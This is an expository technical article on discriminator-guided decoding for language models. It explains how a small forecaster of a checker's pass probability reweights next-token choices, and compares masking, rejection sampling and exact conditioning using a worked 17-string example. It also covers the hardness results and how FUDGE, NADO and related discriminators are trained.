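# Guiding a language model with a separately trained discriminator, and using that discriminator on other models

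## What does it mean to steer a language model with a discriminator?

Discriminator guidance is a way to control what a language model, called the base model, writes without changing its weights. A second, usually much smaller model, the discriminator, reads the unfinished text and estimates how likely the finished text is to pass a yes-or-no test, such as whether it contains certain words or parses as a program. These estimates raise or lower the probability of each possible continuation. Researchers developed the method between 2019 and 2023, mostly on models that are small by today's standards, and variants of it remain in use in 2026.

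### How a base model produces text

Language models read and write tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed, numbered list of tokens called its vocabulary. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) treated 20,000 or more entries as typical in *GeDi*, and many current models have well over 100,000.

Suppose the text so far is "The potato is a". From it the model computes one number for each entry in the vocabulary, the logit of that token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

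$$p(v)=\frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2 for "root", 1 for "staple" and 0 for "pretty", the probabilities come to 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by $e$, about 2.7.

These probabilities together are the next-token distribution. Sampling means drawing a token at random from this distribution, appending it to the text, and repeating with the longer text until the model draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $p(y\mid x)=\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the part of the output before token $t$.

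In practice, people adjust the distribution a little before sampling from it. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the usual options. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. None of these methods accounts for where the text is heading.

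Steering can change what a language model writes without changing its weights. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Without steering, GPT-2 continues "The potato" with remarks on cauliflower and garlic mash. When steered towards negative sentiment, it continues that the potato "is a pretty bad idea".

### What a checker decides

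A checker is a function that reads a complete output and returns yes or no. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) call it an oracle in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. They treat it as a black box, so their method needs only its yes-or-no answer.

Many properties can be checked with a rule. A program can search an output for required keywords, count its words, or check whether a piece of code parses. Many such properties can be expressed as a grammar, a formal set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses a grammar for scripts that test a database engine, and mentions program syntax and JSON, a common format for exchanging data, as other cases. Rules can also check verse. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had a model write the second line of a couplet,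 and their checker passed the line only if it was in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, every second one stressed), rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence.

Other properties have no known rule for checking them. Whether a translation is formal is a matter of judgment, so Meng and colleagues used a classifier trained on labelled sentences as the checker. Such a classifier can be wrong. They concede that theirs may react to superficial features, such as a stray "hmm" or "gonna", and they found that the guided model tended to fix those. Steering makes outputs more likely to pass the classifier, but it makes them more likely to be formal only to the extent that the classifier is right.

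Rules also fail, but for a different reason, because a program can apply a rule exactly and still miss the property it is meant to check. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a check for present tense that counts past-tense markers and passes any answer with none, so it also passes answers in the future tense. Yang and Klein's checker passed only 45% of the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets.

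### Why a checker cannot steer on its own

A checker needs a finished output, and by then every token is fixed. In one of Yang and Klein's couplets, the first line ended in "fear", and the model's second line was "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." After "That's", the line has seven syllables. "Clear" would already rhyme, but it would be the eighth syllable in a line that needs ten. Putting "pretty" first makes it the tenth. The couplet checker can't favour "pretty" over "clear" at that point, because the reason to prefer it depends on the words that come next.

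Some properties can be checked while the text is being generated. Yang and Klein call a constraint prefix-checkable if a model can satisfy it just by never choosing a word that immediately violates it. The standard tools for structured output rely on a similar idea, called masking. At each step, they set the probability of every token that leaves no valid ending to zero and rescale the other probabilities, which guarantees that a completed output fits the grammar.

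Masking, however, distorts the probabilities of the valid strings. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example adapted from earlier work. A model writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The grammar accepts 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. If the model writes freely and only the valid strings are kept, 00000 appears once in 17 times. With masking, either first digit is allowed, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 appears half the time. A test of "valid so far" treats the two first digits alike, although only one of the sixteen continuations is valid after a 0 and all of them are valid after a 1.

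### The simpler alternatives

The easiest way to get text with a given property is to ask for it in the prompt. This often helps, but Özgü and colleagues point out that neither prompting nor further training guarantees output that fits a grammar.

Rejection sampling is nearly as simple. It samples a complete output, runs the checker, and starts again if the output fails. The outputs that pass have exactly the right odds, 1 in 17 for 00000 in the example above. If a fraction $s$ of the base model's outputs pass, the average number of tries is $1/s$, so a property that the model meets 1% of the time takes 100 tries on average. The number varies widely, though. At that rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 outputs passes, and it takes 459 tries to be 99% sure of getting one that does. Rates this low do occur. For their database scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues drew 500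 samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, and 2 were valid.

Best-of-K draws a number of complete outputs, K, fixed in advance, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With a yes-or-no checker, this amounts to rejection sampling that stops after K tries; at a 1% success rate and K = 16, at least one output passes about 15% of the time. Best-of-K makes more sense with graded scores, such as a trained model's rating of how helpful an answer is. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) identify two drawbacks in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. High scores may require an unreasonably large K, and the user sees nothing until all K outputs are complete, which is hard to tolerate when the output is an essay.

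Fine-tuning, which further trains the base model's own weights, does the extra computation before the model is used, so generating each output takes no more computation than before. But every new property requires training the large model again, and this can make the model worse in other ways. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, list lost fluency and lost diversity among the risks. Yang and Klein add that it is hard to separate the wanted property from other features specific to the training texts. A model fine-tuned on formal letters may well pick up their subject matter along with their formality.

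Current versions try to limit this drift. In *GrammarRL* (2026), a grammar mask constrains what the model writes during training, and the model learns from the scores of its complete outputs. A penalty discourages it from moving away from a frozen copy of the original model.

### Measuring the distance from the base model

That penalty needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over outputs,

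$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$ is the average, over outputs drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output is under $q$ than under $p$. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value, and it is infinite if $q$ can produce an output that $p$ cannot.

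In the binary-digit example, masking and rejection sampling both produce only strings that pass the checker, but masking changes the base model's distribution about twice as much, as measured by KL divergence (with natural logarithms). Masking makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as it is under the base model and leaves the probabilities of the other sixteen valid strings unchanged, which gives a divergence of 1.39 from the base model. Rejection sampling makes all seventeen valid strings more likely by the same factor, 32/17, which gives a divergence of 0.63.

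Mudgal and colleagues use KL divergence from the base model as a stand-in for two kinds of harm, the loss of other abilities and the over-optimisation of an imperfect score. A large divergence can be harmless and a small one harmful, but the measure allows very different methods to be compared. For best-of-K, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence is at most $\log K-(K-1)/K$, or about 1.8 for K = 16 and 3.6 for K = 100.

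### The discriminator as a forecaster

Masking does not account for a prefix's success probability, which is the chance that the base model, continuing from that prefix, produces an output that passes the checker. In the example, this probability is 1/16 when the output starts with 0 and 1 when it starts with 1. It can't be calculated by enumeration for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{47}$ continuations of just ten tokens. One could estimate it by sampling some continuations from every candidate prefix and counting the passes, but that would repeat the computation of rejection sampling at each token.

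A discriminator is a model trained to estimate directly from a prefix the probability that the text will pass the checker once the base model finishes it. If the discriminator is good, about 30% of the prefixes to which it assigns 30% should end in a pass when the base model finishes them. To guide the base model, we multiply each candidate token's probability by the discriminator's estimate for the prefix that token would create, then rescale the results to sum to 1. The next token is drawn from this guided distribution.

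The forecast is specific to one base model and one checker. A half-written program that a strong coding model would nearly always complete correctly may be too hard for a weaker model to finish. So a discriminator trained for one base model may not work on another. When it does, researchers call this transfer.

PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues, posted in December 2019 and presented in 2020) attached a small classifier to the base model's hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its logits. At every token, it used the classifier's gradients to push those activations towards the wanted attribute. GeDi (Krause and colleagues, posted in 2020 and published in 2021) instead used a smaller language model to reweight the next-token distribution, and ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM in Krause and colleagues' tests. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier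 to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have the wanted property. NADO (Meng and colleagues, 2022) defined the target as the probability that the base model itself would produce a text with that property, and trained on the base model's own samples. Controlled Decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from yes-or-no properties to numerical rewards. It also added blockwise guidance, in which the discriminator scores several short continuations and the best one is kept.

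More recent work has mostly changed the model that makes the forecast. Weng and colleagues fit a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the base model, because it lets them calculate the forecast exactly. Özgü and colleagues built a corrector that reads the parser's state and can be as small as a logistic regression. *KARL* (2026) uses a much larger model, a language model with four billion parameters, to choose among an agent's partial answers.

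Papers give similar discriminators different names, including prefix scorer, value function, value model and guide. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues call the quantity the discriminator estimates "expected future grammaticality", Weng and colleagues call it "expected attribute probability", *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls it a "survival probability" and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calls it "future validity". With a yes-or-no checker, these are all the success probability. Wang and colleagues' survey even classifies PPLM as classifier-guided decoding and FUDGE as heuristic-guided decoding.

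"Steering" is also ambiguous. In much current work it means adding a vector to the base model's hidden states, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) does just before the layer that computes the logits. PPLM is closer to this sense than GeDi, FUDGE and NADO, which need only the base model's output probabilities.

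## How does a verdict on a whole output change the choice of the next token?

A checker judges finished outputs, but guidance has to affect the choice of the next token. Connecting the two means deciding how often each finished output should appear, then working backwards to the token probabilities that produce those frequencies.

### The target distribution

Write $C(y)$ for the checker's answer on a complete output $y$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the formulas leave it out. The target is the base model's own distribution, conditioned on a pass:

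$$q^*(y)=\frac{p(y)\,C(y)}{R},\qquad R=\sum_y p(y)\,C(y)$$

$R$ is the success probability before the model has written anything. Outputs that fail get probability zero, and every output that passes becomes $1/R$ times as likely. Rejection sampling produces exactly this distribution, but slowly.

Conditioning on the checker's approval multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the base model makes "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times more likely than the same sentence about Africa, and both sentences pass the checker. The first is still 100 times more likely under the target distribution, so conditioning preserves the base model's knowledge about potatoes.

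Plenty of other distributions also contain nothing but passing outputs. A model that repeated one valid sentence forever would have such a distribution. What singles out $q^*$ is that it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. For any distribution $q$ that produces only passing outputs,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)-\log R$$

This holds because $p(y)=R\,q^*(y)$ for every output that passes. The term $-\log R$ is the same for every candidate $q$, and the other term is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$. In the earlier binary-digit example, 17 of 32 equally likely strings are valid, so rejection sampling has a divergence of $-\log(17/32) \approx 0.63$, the lowest possible for a method whose outputs always pass. Masking had a divergence of 1.39, of which 0.75 was avoidable.

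Meng and colleagues mistakenly state this minimisation with the two distributions swapped, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$. The swapped divergence is infinite whenever $q$ excludes an output that $p$ can produce. Every admissible $q$ must exclude the failing outputs, so the divergence is infinite for all candidates and cannot be used to choose between them. Their solution is still correct because it minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, and the rest of their derivation uses only the solution.

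### From whole outputs to tokens

Now let $R(y_{\le t})$ be the success probability of the prefix that ends with token $t$. The next-token rule that produces the target is

$$q^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{R(y_{\le t})}{R(y_{<t})}$$

A token becomes more likely if it raises the chance of passing and less likely if it lowers it, in exact proportion.

We can check the rule by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in a whole output. Each success probability appears in the numerator for one token and in the denominator for the next, so all but two cancel. The success probability of the complete output remains in the numerator, and $R$, the success probability of the empty prefix, remains in the denominator. The former equals $C(y)$ because no tokens are left to sample. The product is therefore $p(y)C(y)/R$, as required.

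The rule also needs no further rescaling, because the success probability of a prefix is the average of the success probabilities one token later, weighted by the base model's own probabilities:

$$R(y_{<t})=\sum_{y_t}p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,R(y_{\le t})$$

Meng and colleagues prove that no other token-by-token rule gives the same distribution over outputs. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that, by the chain rule of probability, every distribution over sequences of bounded length corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions.

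Yang and Klein reached the same rule through Bayes' rule, which is probably the easiest way to remember it:

$$P(\text{token}\mid\text{prefix, pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{prefix, token})\;P(\text{token}\mid\text{prefix})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{prefix})}$$

In Bayes' rule, the base model provides the prior, the discriminator provides the likelihood, and the denominator is the same for every candidate token. *Attention Meets Reachability* identifies this construction as a Doob h-transform, the standard way to condition a random process on a later event, with the success probability as $h$.

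Only the ratios between the candidates' success probabilities affect the guidance. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *DiNADO* that multiplying them all by the same constant, such as one half, leaves the guided distribution unchanged, so infinitely many functions produce the same guidance. Because softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, a program can apply the whole correction by adding $\log R(y_{\le t})$ to each token's logit.

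The discriminator predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property, so it can favour a token that doesn't have that property itself. In one of Yang and Klein's experiments, the goal was to write about space, and a list of space words represented the topic. The guided model wrote "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list, but it made a later "Earth" more likely. Kim and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a checker forbids the word "malaria". Under the target distribution, the model is less likely to even start a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, because that sentence could well lead to "malaria". If a program only blocks the word when it comes up, the model starts such sentences as often as before and then has to finish them another way.

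### Seventeen strings, worked through

In the binary-digit example from Özgü and colleagues, the valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. The example is small enough to calculate in full.

The success probability is 17/32 before the first digit, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the correction factors are

$$\frac{1/16}{17/32}=\frac{2}{17}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{17/32}=\frac{32}{17}$$

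Multiplying each by the base probability of 1/2 gives a probability of 1/17 for a first 0 and 16/17 for a first 1, whereas masking leaves both at 1/2.

If the first digit was 0, writing another 0 raises the success probability from 1/16 to 1/8. That factor of 2 raises the second 0's probability from 1/2 to 1. Writing a 1 drops the success probability to zero, so the rule excludes it, just as a mask would. The same happens at the remaining digits, so 00000 ends up with probability 1/17. If the first digit was 1, every continuation is valid, so all the factors are 1 and the base model's probabilities don't change. Each of the sixteen strings that start with 1 has probability 16/17 times 1/16, which is also 1/17.

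Here all of the difference between masking and exact conditioning comes from the first digit. In general, the two agree at a step if all the legal tokens have the same success probability, and they differ more as those probabilities spread out.

The method is the same when the base probabilities are unequal. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives an example where the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, but it seldom stops in the right place, so the chance of a valid output is 10% after "a" and 1% after "b". Masking leaves the probability of "b" at 40%. Multiplying each token's base probability by its chance of leading to a valid output gives 0.06 for "a" and 0.004 for "b", so the correct probability of "b" is about 6%.

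### The exponential rule

Bayes' rule needs a yes-or-no event. Many properties that people want to steer come as numerical rewards instead, and a reward need not behave like a probability. In one of their experiments, Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long answers with $\log(T/1024)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which is negative for any answer shorter than 1,024 tokens. For such cases their method, Controlled Decoding, uses another rule. Let $V$ be the expected reward of the finished text if the base model continues from a given prefix. The guided probability of a token $z$ after the prefix $y_{<t}$ is

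$$\pi(z\mid y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(z\mid y_{<t})\;e^{\lambda V(y_{<t},z)}$$

where $\lambda\ge 0$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\lambda=0$ the base model is unchanged.

The rule solves an optimisation problem at each token, which weighs the gain in expected reward against the distance from the base model:

$$J(\pi)=\lambda\Big[\sum_z \pi(z)\,V(y_{<t},z)-V(y_{<t})\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

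The term in brackets is the advantage, which is how much the expected reward rises when the next token is chosen from $\pi$ instead of $p$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of trade-off a KL-regularised objective. Rearranging the terms shows that $J$ equals a constant minus the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the exponential rule, so only that rule maximises $J$.

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, $V$ is the probability of success. The two rules then use the same probabilities but turn them into different token weights. For the 17 strings with $\lambda=1$, the weights for the first digit are $e^{1/16}\approx 1.06$ for a 0 and $e\approx 2.72$ for a 1, so the model starts with 0 about 28% of the time, when the correct share is 6%. After that 0, a string that continues with 1 cannot pass. The digit 1 therefore has an expected reward of zero, but because $e^0=1$, it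 keeps its full base weight, and the model picks it 47% of the time.

Raising $\lambda$ does not fix this. At $\lambda\approx 2.96$ the first digit has the right distribution, with 0 at 1/17, but the hopeless 1 after it still has a 41% chance. No finite $\lambda$ brings the probability of a hopeless token to zero. A larger $\lambda$ also makes 0 too rare as the first digit. At $\lambda=5$ the model starts with 0 less than 1% of the time, and in the limit it never does, so the valid string 00000 disappears. Strong guidance under this rule favours the tokens most likely to lead to a pass instead of keeping all passing strings in their original proportions.

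This happens because the exponential rule averages the reward over possible endings before exponentiating. The same trade-off can be set for whole outputs instead of single tokens, by maximising $\lambda$ times the expected reward minus the KL divergence of the entire output distribution. The solution is $q(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the reward; Blondel and colleagues give this form for $\lambda=1$. Factoring it into tokens weights each token by the *average of the exponential*, which for a yes-or-no checker is $1+(e^\lambda-1)R(y_{\le t})$. A first 0 then has a 6.4% chance at $\lambda=5$, and this chance approaches 1/17 as $\lambda$ grows. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise objective is more restrictive than the whole-output one, which is the usual objective in training language models on human preferences.

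Replacing $\lambda V$ with $\log R$ gives exact conditioning, as in Bayes' rule, because it takes the logarithm after averaging the checker's answers over continuations. Using the logarithm of each answer as the reward would average the logarithms instead, and that average is minus infinity for any prefix with even one failing continuation. It would therefore rule out a first 0 altogether.

In practice, the Bayesian and exponential rules differ less on hopeless tokens than their formulas suggest. Lu and colleagues note that neural networks always output finite numbers on the logarithmic scale, so a learned success probability is never exactly zero. But as the discriminator improves, the Bayesian rule can still bring a hopeless token's weight arbitrarily close to zero, while the exponential rule leaves it at full base weight before rescaling, even with a perfect discriminator.

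The Bayesian rule has no setting for how strongly the discriminator affects the choice of token, though one would be useful. Yang and Klein mention that multiplying the discriminator's logits by a constant could add this setting, but they chose not to do so because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

### Asking for a pass some of the time

Sometimes a property should hold often rather than always. Meng and colleagues give the example of wanting 80% of sentences to be about sports. If $r$ is now the desired pass rate, the closest distribution to the base model scales all passing outputs by one factor and all failing outputs by another:

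$$\alpha=\frac{r}{R},\qquad \beta=\frac{1-r}{1-R}$$

The rule for tokens has the same shape as before, with a blend of the two factors in place of the success probability:

$$q(y_t\mid y_{<t})=p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{\alpha R(y_{\le t})+\beta\,(1-R(y_{\le t}))}{\alpha R(y_{<t})+\beta\,(1-R(y_{<t}))}$$

Setting $r=1$ makes $\beta$ zero and restores the hard rule, while setting $r=R$ makes both factors 1 and restores the base model. For $r$ strictly between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is finite and has this minimum whichever order the distributions are in.

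For the 17 strings and $r=0.8$, $\alpha$ is about 1.51 and $\beta$ about 0.43. A first 0 has a probability of 24.7%, of which 20 points come from invalid strings and 4.7 from 00000. The whole-output trade-off gives the same distribution when $e^\lambda=\alpha/\beta$, which here means $\lambda\approx 1.26$, so choosing a pass rate is equivalent to choosing a strength.

The soft rule needs a more accurate discriminator than the hard rule does. It uses both $R(y_{\le t})$ and $1-R(y_{\le t})$, so an error that multiplies every value of $R$ by the same factor no longer cancels. It also needs the success probability of the prompt itself, which the hard rule does not require.

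The table compares the rules on the 17-string example, assuming perfect forecasts.

| Rule | First digit is 0 | Output passes | Output is 00000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 53% | 3.1% |
| Masking | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Exact conditioning | 5.9% | 100% | 5.9% |
| Exponential, $\lambda=1$ | 28% | 76% | 3.8% |
| Exponential, $\lambda=5$ | 0.9% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Soft constraint, $r=0.8$ | 25% | 80% | 4.7% |

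### Why the target is out of reach in general

All of this assumes that the success probabilities are known. Computing them by enumeration is infeasible for a real model, and Kim and colleagues prove that no fast shortcut works in general if P ≠ NP. This is the widely held conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly. If it is true, there exist a base model and a checker, both fast to run, such that no fast token-by-token model has the target distribution. "Fast" means that the computation time grows at most polynomially with the length of the text, as it does for all standard language models.

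The proof uses one such problem, 3SAT. An instance is a list of clauses about variables that can be true (1) or false (0). Each clause lists up to three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Here is an instance with two clauses: "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$; not $x_1$ or not $x_3$". The assignment 1 1 0 satisfies both clauses, while 0 1 0 violates the first. Suppose the base model writes a 3SAT instance followed by a proposed assignment, and gives every combination a positive probability. A random string generator would suffice. The checker passes the text if the assignment satisfies all the clauses, which is quick to verify.

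Suppose a fast model matched the target. It could begin a text with a given 3SAT instance only if at least one assignment satisfied that instance, because otherwise no ending would pass. Anyone could then decide whether an instance has a solution by feeding it to the model as a prefix and multiplying the token probabilities, since the product would be positive only if a solution exists. That would solve 3SAT quickly, contradicting P ≠ NP. The argument depends only on which texts have a probability above zero, so it also shows that a fast model cannot produce even the same *set* of outputs as the target, whatever probabilities it gives them.

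The theorem is consistent with the factoring above because the next-token rule for the target always exists, though it may not be possible to compute it in reasonable time. Blondel and colleagues find the same asymmetry in their setting, where converting next-token scores to whole-sequence scores takes time proportional to the length, while the explicit calculation in the other direction takes exponential time. Kim and colleagues built on *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, by Lin, Jaech and colleagues, which showed that no amount of training data or training computation removes the limit, and that only parameters that grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text could.

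The success probability can be hard to compute even when the checker is simple. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows this with a checker that tests only whether the output has a given length. The hard problem is in the base model, not in the checker as in the 3SAT construction. The model writes a random assignment to a fixed logical formula, stops at once if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one more token before stopping. The success probability for the shorter length is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing it means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. The same result covers lines of verse with an exact number of syllables.

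Both results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works for every fast model and every fast checker, and their proofs use contrived models. They don't imply that formality, keywords or JSON are hard to forecast for a particular language model, or limit how closely an approximation can come in ordinary cases. They also don't apply to rejection sampling, which has no limit on its running time and so reaches the target exactly.

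Some cases are easy. If the checker only requires the text to begin with certain words, the program can supply those words and let the base model continue. If the base model has a limited number of states, as in a model that uses only the last few words, and the text must match a simple pattern, a program can combine the states with the pattern and calculate every success probability by working backwards from the end. Pachet and Roy stress that both conditions are necessary, since a simple pattern does not help if the model's next token can depend on everything before it.

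A neural language model's predictions depend on all the preceding text, so Weng and colleagues make their forecast with a hidden Markov model that imitates the base model but has a limited number of states. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier use of the same idea, by Zhang and colleagues in 2023. For any constraint that a finite-state machine can check, and a given maximum length, success probabilities can be computed exactly for the hidden Markov model, and combining them with the base model produces only valid text. However, the relative probabilities of the valid outputs are accurate only to the extent that the hidden Markov model resembles the base model. The alternative is to learn the success probability from samples of the base model's outputs, which also works for checkers that no finite-state machine can express.

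## How is the discriminator trained?

The true success probability of a prefix is not available as a training label, so the discriminator has to learn it from complete outputs and the checker's result for each one.

### The basic recipe

The training procedure of Meng and colleagues comes down to five steps:

1. Pick a prompt and sample a complete output from the base model.
2. Run the checker on the output to get a label, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
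3. Give that label to every prefix of the output, from the empty one to the full text.
4. Let the discriminator predict the label from each prefix, and adjust its weights to reduce the cross-entropy. For a prediction $r$, this loss is $-\log r$ if the label is 1 and $-\log(1-r)$ if it is 0.
5. Repeat with new outputs.

An output of 50 tokens gives 51 training examples for one run of the checker.

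Step 3 looks wrong at first. In the binary-digit example, 01101 fails, so its first digit becomes a training prefix with the label 0, even though a string that starts with 0 can still pass. When the base model happens to write 00000, the same prefix gets the label 1. Neither label is the true value, 1/16. But one in sixteen of the base model's strings that start with 0 passes, so the labels average out to 1/16, and the average is what minimises cross-entropy. If the success probability of a prefix is $R$, the expected loss there is

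$$-R\log r-(1-R)\log(1-r)$$

and its derivative is zero only at $r=R$. For the prefix 0, predicting 1/16 costs 0.23 on average, predicting 1/2 costs 0.69 and predicting 1/100 costs 0.30.

Squared error has the same minimiser and also works for numerical rewards, so Mudgal and colleagues use it. They prove that training on these noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the loss computed with the true values. The proof assumes some regularity conditions and requires the outputs to come from the base model. Training can tolerate the noise because a label's deviations from the true value average to zero, and so do their effects on the weights. A stationary point is only a point where the gradient is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible discriminator.

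With a real language model, almost every prefix longer than a few tokens occurs only once in the training data. The discriminator then has only one label, 0 or 1, for each of these prefixes, so it has to combine the labels of similar prefixes. A large discriminator trained on a small dataset can instead memorise which outputs passed.

### Scorers that have seen only complete outputs

Skipping step 3 is tempting, because many developers already have a model that scores complete answers. Such reward models learn from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. ARGS, a 2024 method by Khanov and colleagues, applies a reward model of this kind directly to prefixes. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that its scores for prefixes can be anything at all. The usual loss for a pair, named after Bradley and Terry,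 is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. No prefix appears in this loss, so nothing in it constrains the scores of prefixes.

In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, Rashid (2026) proves this by writing an answer's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training determines the sum but not how it is divided among the tokens, so a scorer could assign the whole score to the last token and zero to the rest. Guidance with that scorer would leave the base model's choices unchanged until the last token.

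A trained network usually won't be this extreme, since some of what it learned about whole answers will carry over to partial ones. But training on whole answers doesn't control how much carries over. For example, a classifier trained to tell valid JSON from invalid JSON will likely reject a half-written document because the closing bracket is missing.

To fix this, Rashid and colleagues apply step 3 to pairs. They treat each prefix of the preferred answer as preferred to the prefix of the same length from the other answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefixes' scores then gives the probability that the first one leads to the preferred answer. In their experiments, this worked better than ARGS and Controlled Decoding. However, the probability describes how answers in the preference dataset continue, and the base model may continue the same prefix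 differently.

### Whose text should the discriminator learn from?

The same problem arises with any training text that the base model didn't write. Suppose that half the sentences beginning with "So, you" in some corpus are formal, but a translation model that has written "So, you" completes the sentence formally only 10% of the time. A discriminator trained on the corpus will estimate a 50% chance that the sentence will be formal, but the right estimate for guiding the translation model is 10%.

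FUDGE and NADO train their discriminators on different data in their experiments on formal translation. Both steer Marian, a translation model, to turn transcripts of casual Spanish conversations into formal English. For FUDGE, Yang and Klein trained the discriminator on GYAFC, an existing collection of sentences with formality labels. For NADO, Meng and colleagues sampled eight translations of each of 10,000 Spanish sentences from Marian and labelled the resulting 80,000 translations with a formality classifier. FUDGE used a similar number of examples, about 105,000. BLEU measured translation quality by scoring the overlap between each translation and reference translations, which were fluent rewrites by people. A separate classifier scored formality from 0 to 1.

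| Method | BLEU | Average formality |
|---|---|---|
| Marian without guidance | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO, ordinary sampling | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, samples at temperature 5/4 | 21.04 | 0.53 |
| NADO, samples at temperature 5/3 | 20.77 | 0.52 |

Formality scores alone would be misleading here. Yang and Klein also passed Marian's translations through a model that rewrites text in a formal style. The output scored 0.96 on formality but only 7.87 on BLEU, because the rewriting lost much of the original meaning.

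NADO's lead over FUDGE is about three BLEU points, with a slight gain in formality. Meng and colleagues conjecture that it comes from training on the base model's own samples. That may be right, but their comparison can't show it, because several other things changed at the same time:

- NADO's discriminator reads the Spanish sentence. FUDGE's sees only the English written so far, on the assumption that formality is independent of the Spanish sentence's meaning.
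- NADO shares Marian's encoder, the part that processes the Spanish, and adds a three-layer transformer. FUDGE uses an LSTM, an older and simpler kind of network.
- NADO's training sentences come from the same conversations corpus as the test. FUDGE's come from the entertainment and music section of GYAFC.
- NADO's loss includes the consistency penalty described below.
- FUDGE considers only the base model's 200 likeliest tokens at each step.

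The first difference alone could matter a lot, since the Spanish sentence largely determines how the English will continue. Meng and colleagues also report no error bars. Training the same network separately on each dataset would settle the question.

You also can't always tell from a method's name which of the two kinds of data it uses. In their poetry and topic experiments, Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's discriminators on 10 million texts sampled from GPT2-Medium, which was also the base model. The theoretical reason to prefer the base model's own samples is that the success probability minimises the loss only when the discriminator is trained on them.

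### When almost nothing passes

If few of the base model's samples pass, a discriminator trained on them can reach a low loss without learning anything useful. For example, only 0.4% of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' database scripts were valid. A discriminator that predicted 0.4% for every prefix would have an average loss of 0.026 on such data, but it would never favour one token over another.

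One could show the discriminator each passing output many times over. Yang and Klein did not balance their labels, and they think that doing so would probably have helped. It has a cost, though. If every pass appears $k$ times, the minimiser is no longer $R$ but

$$\frac{kR}{kR+1-R}$$

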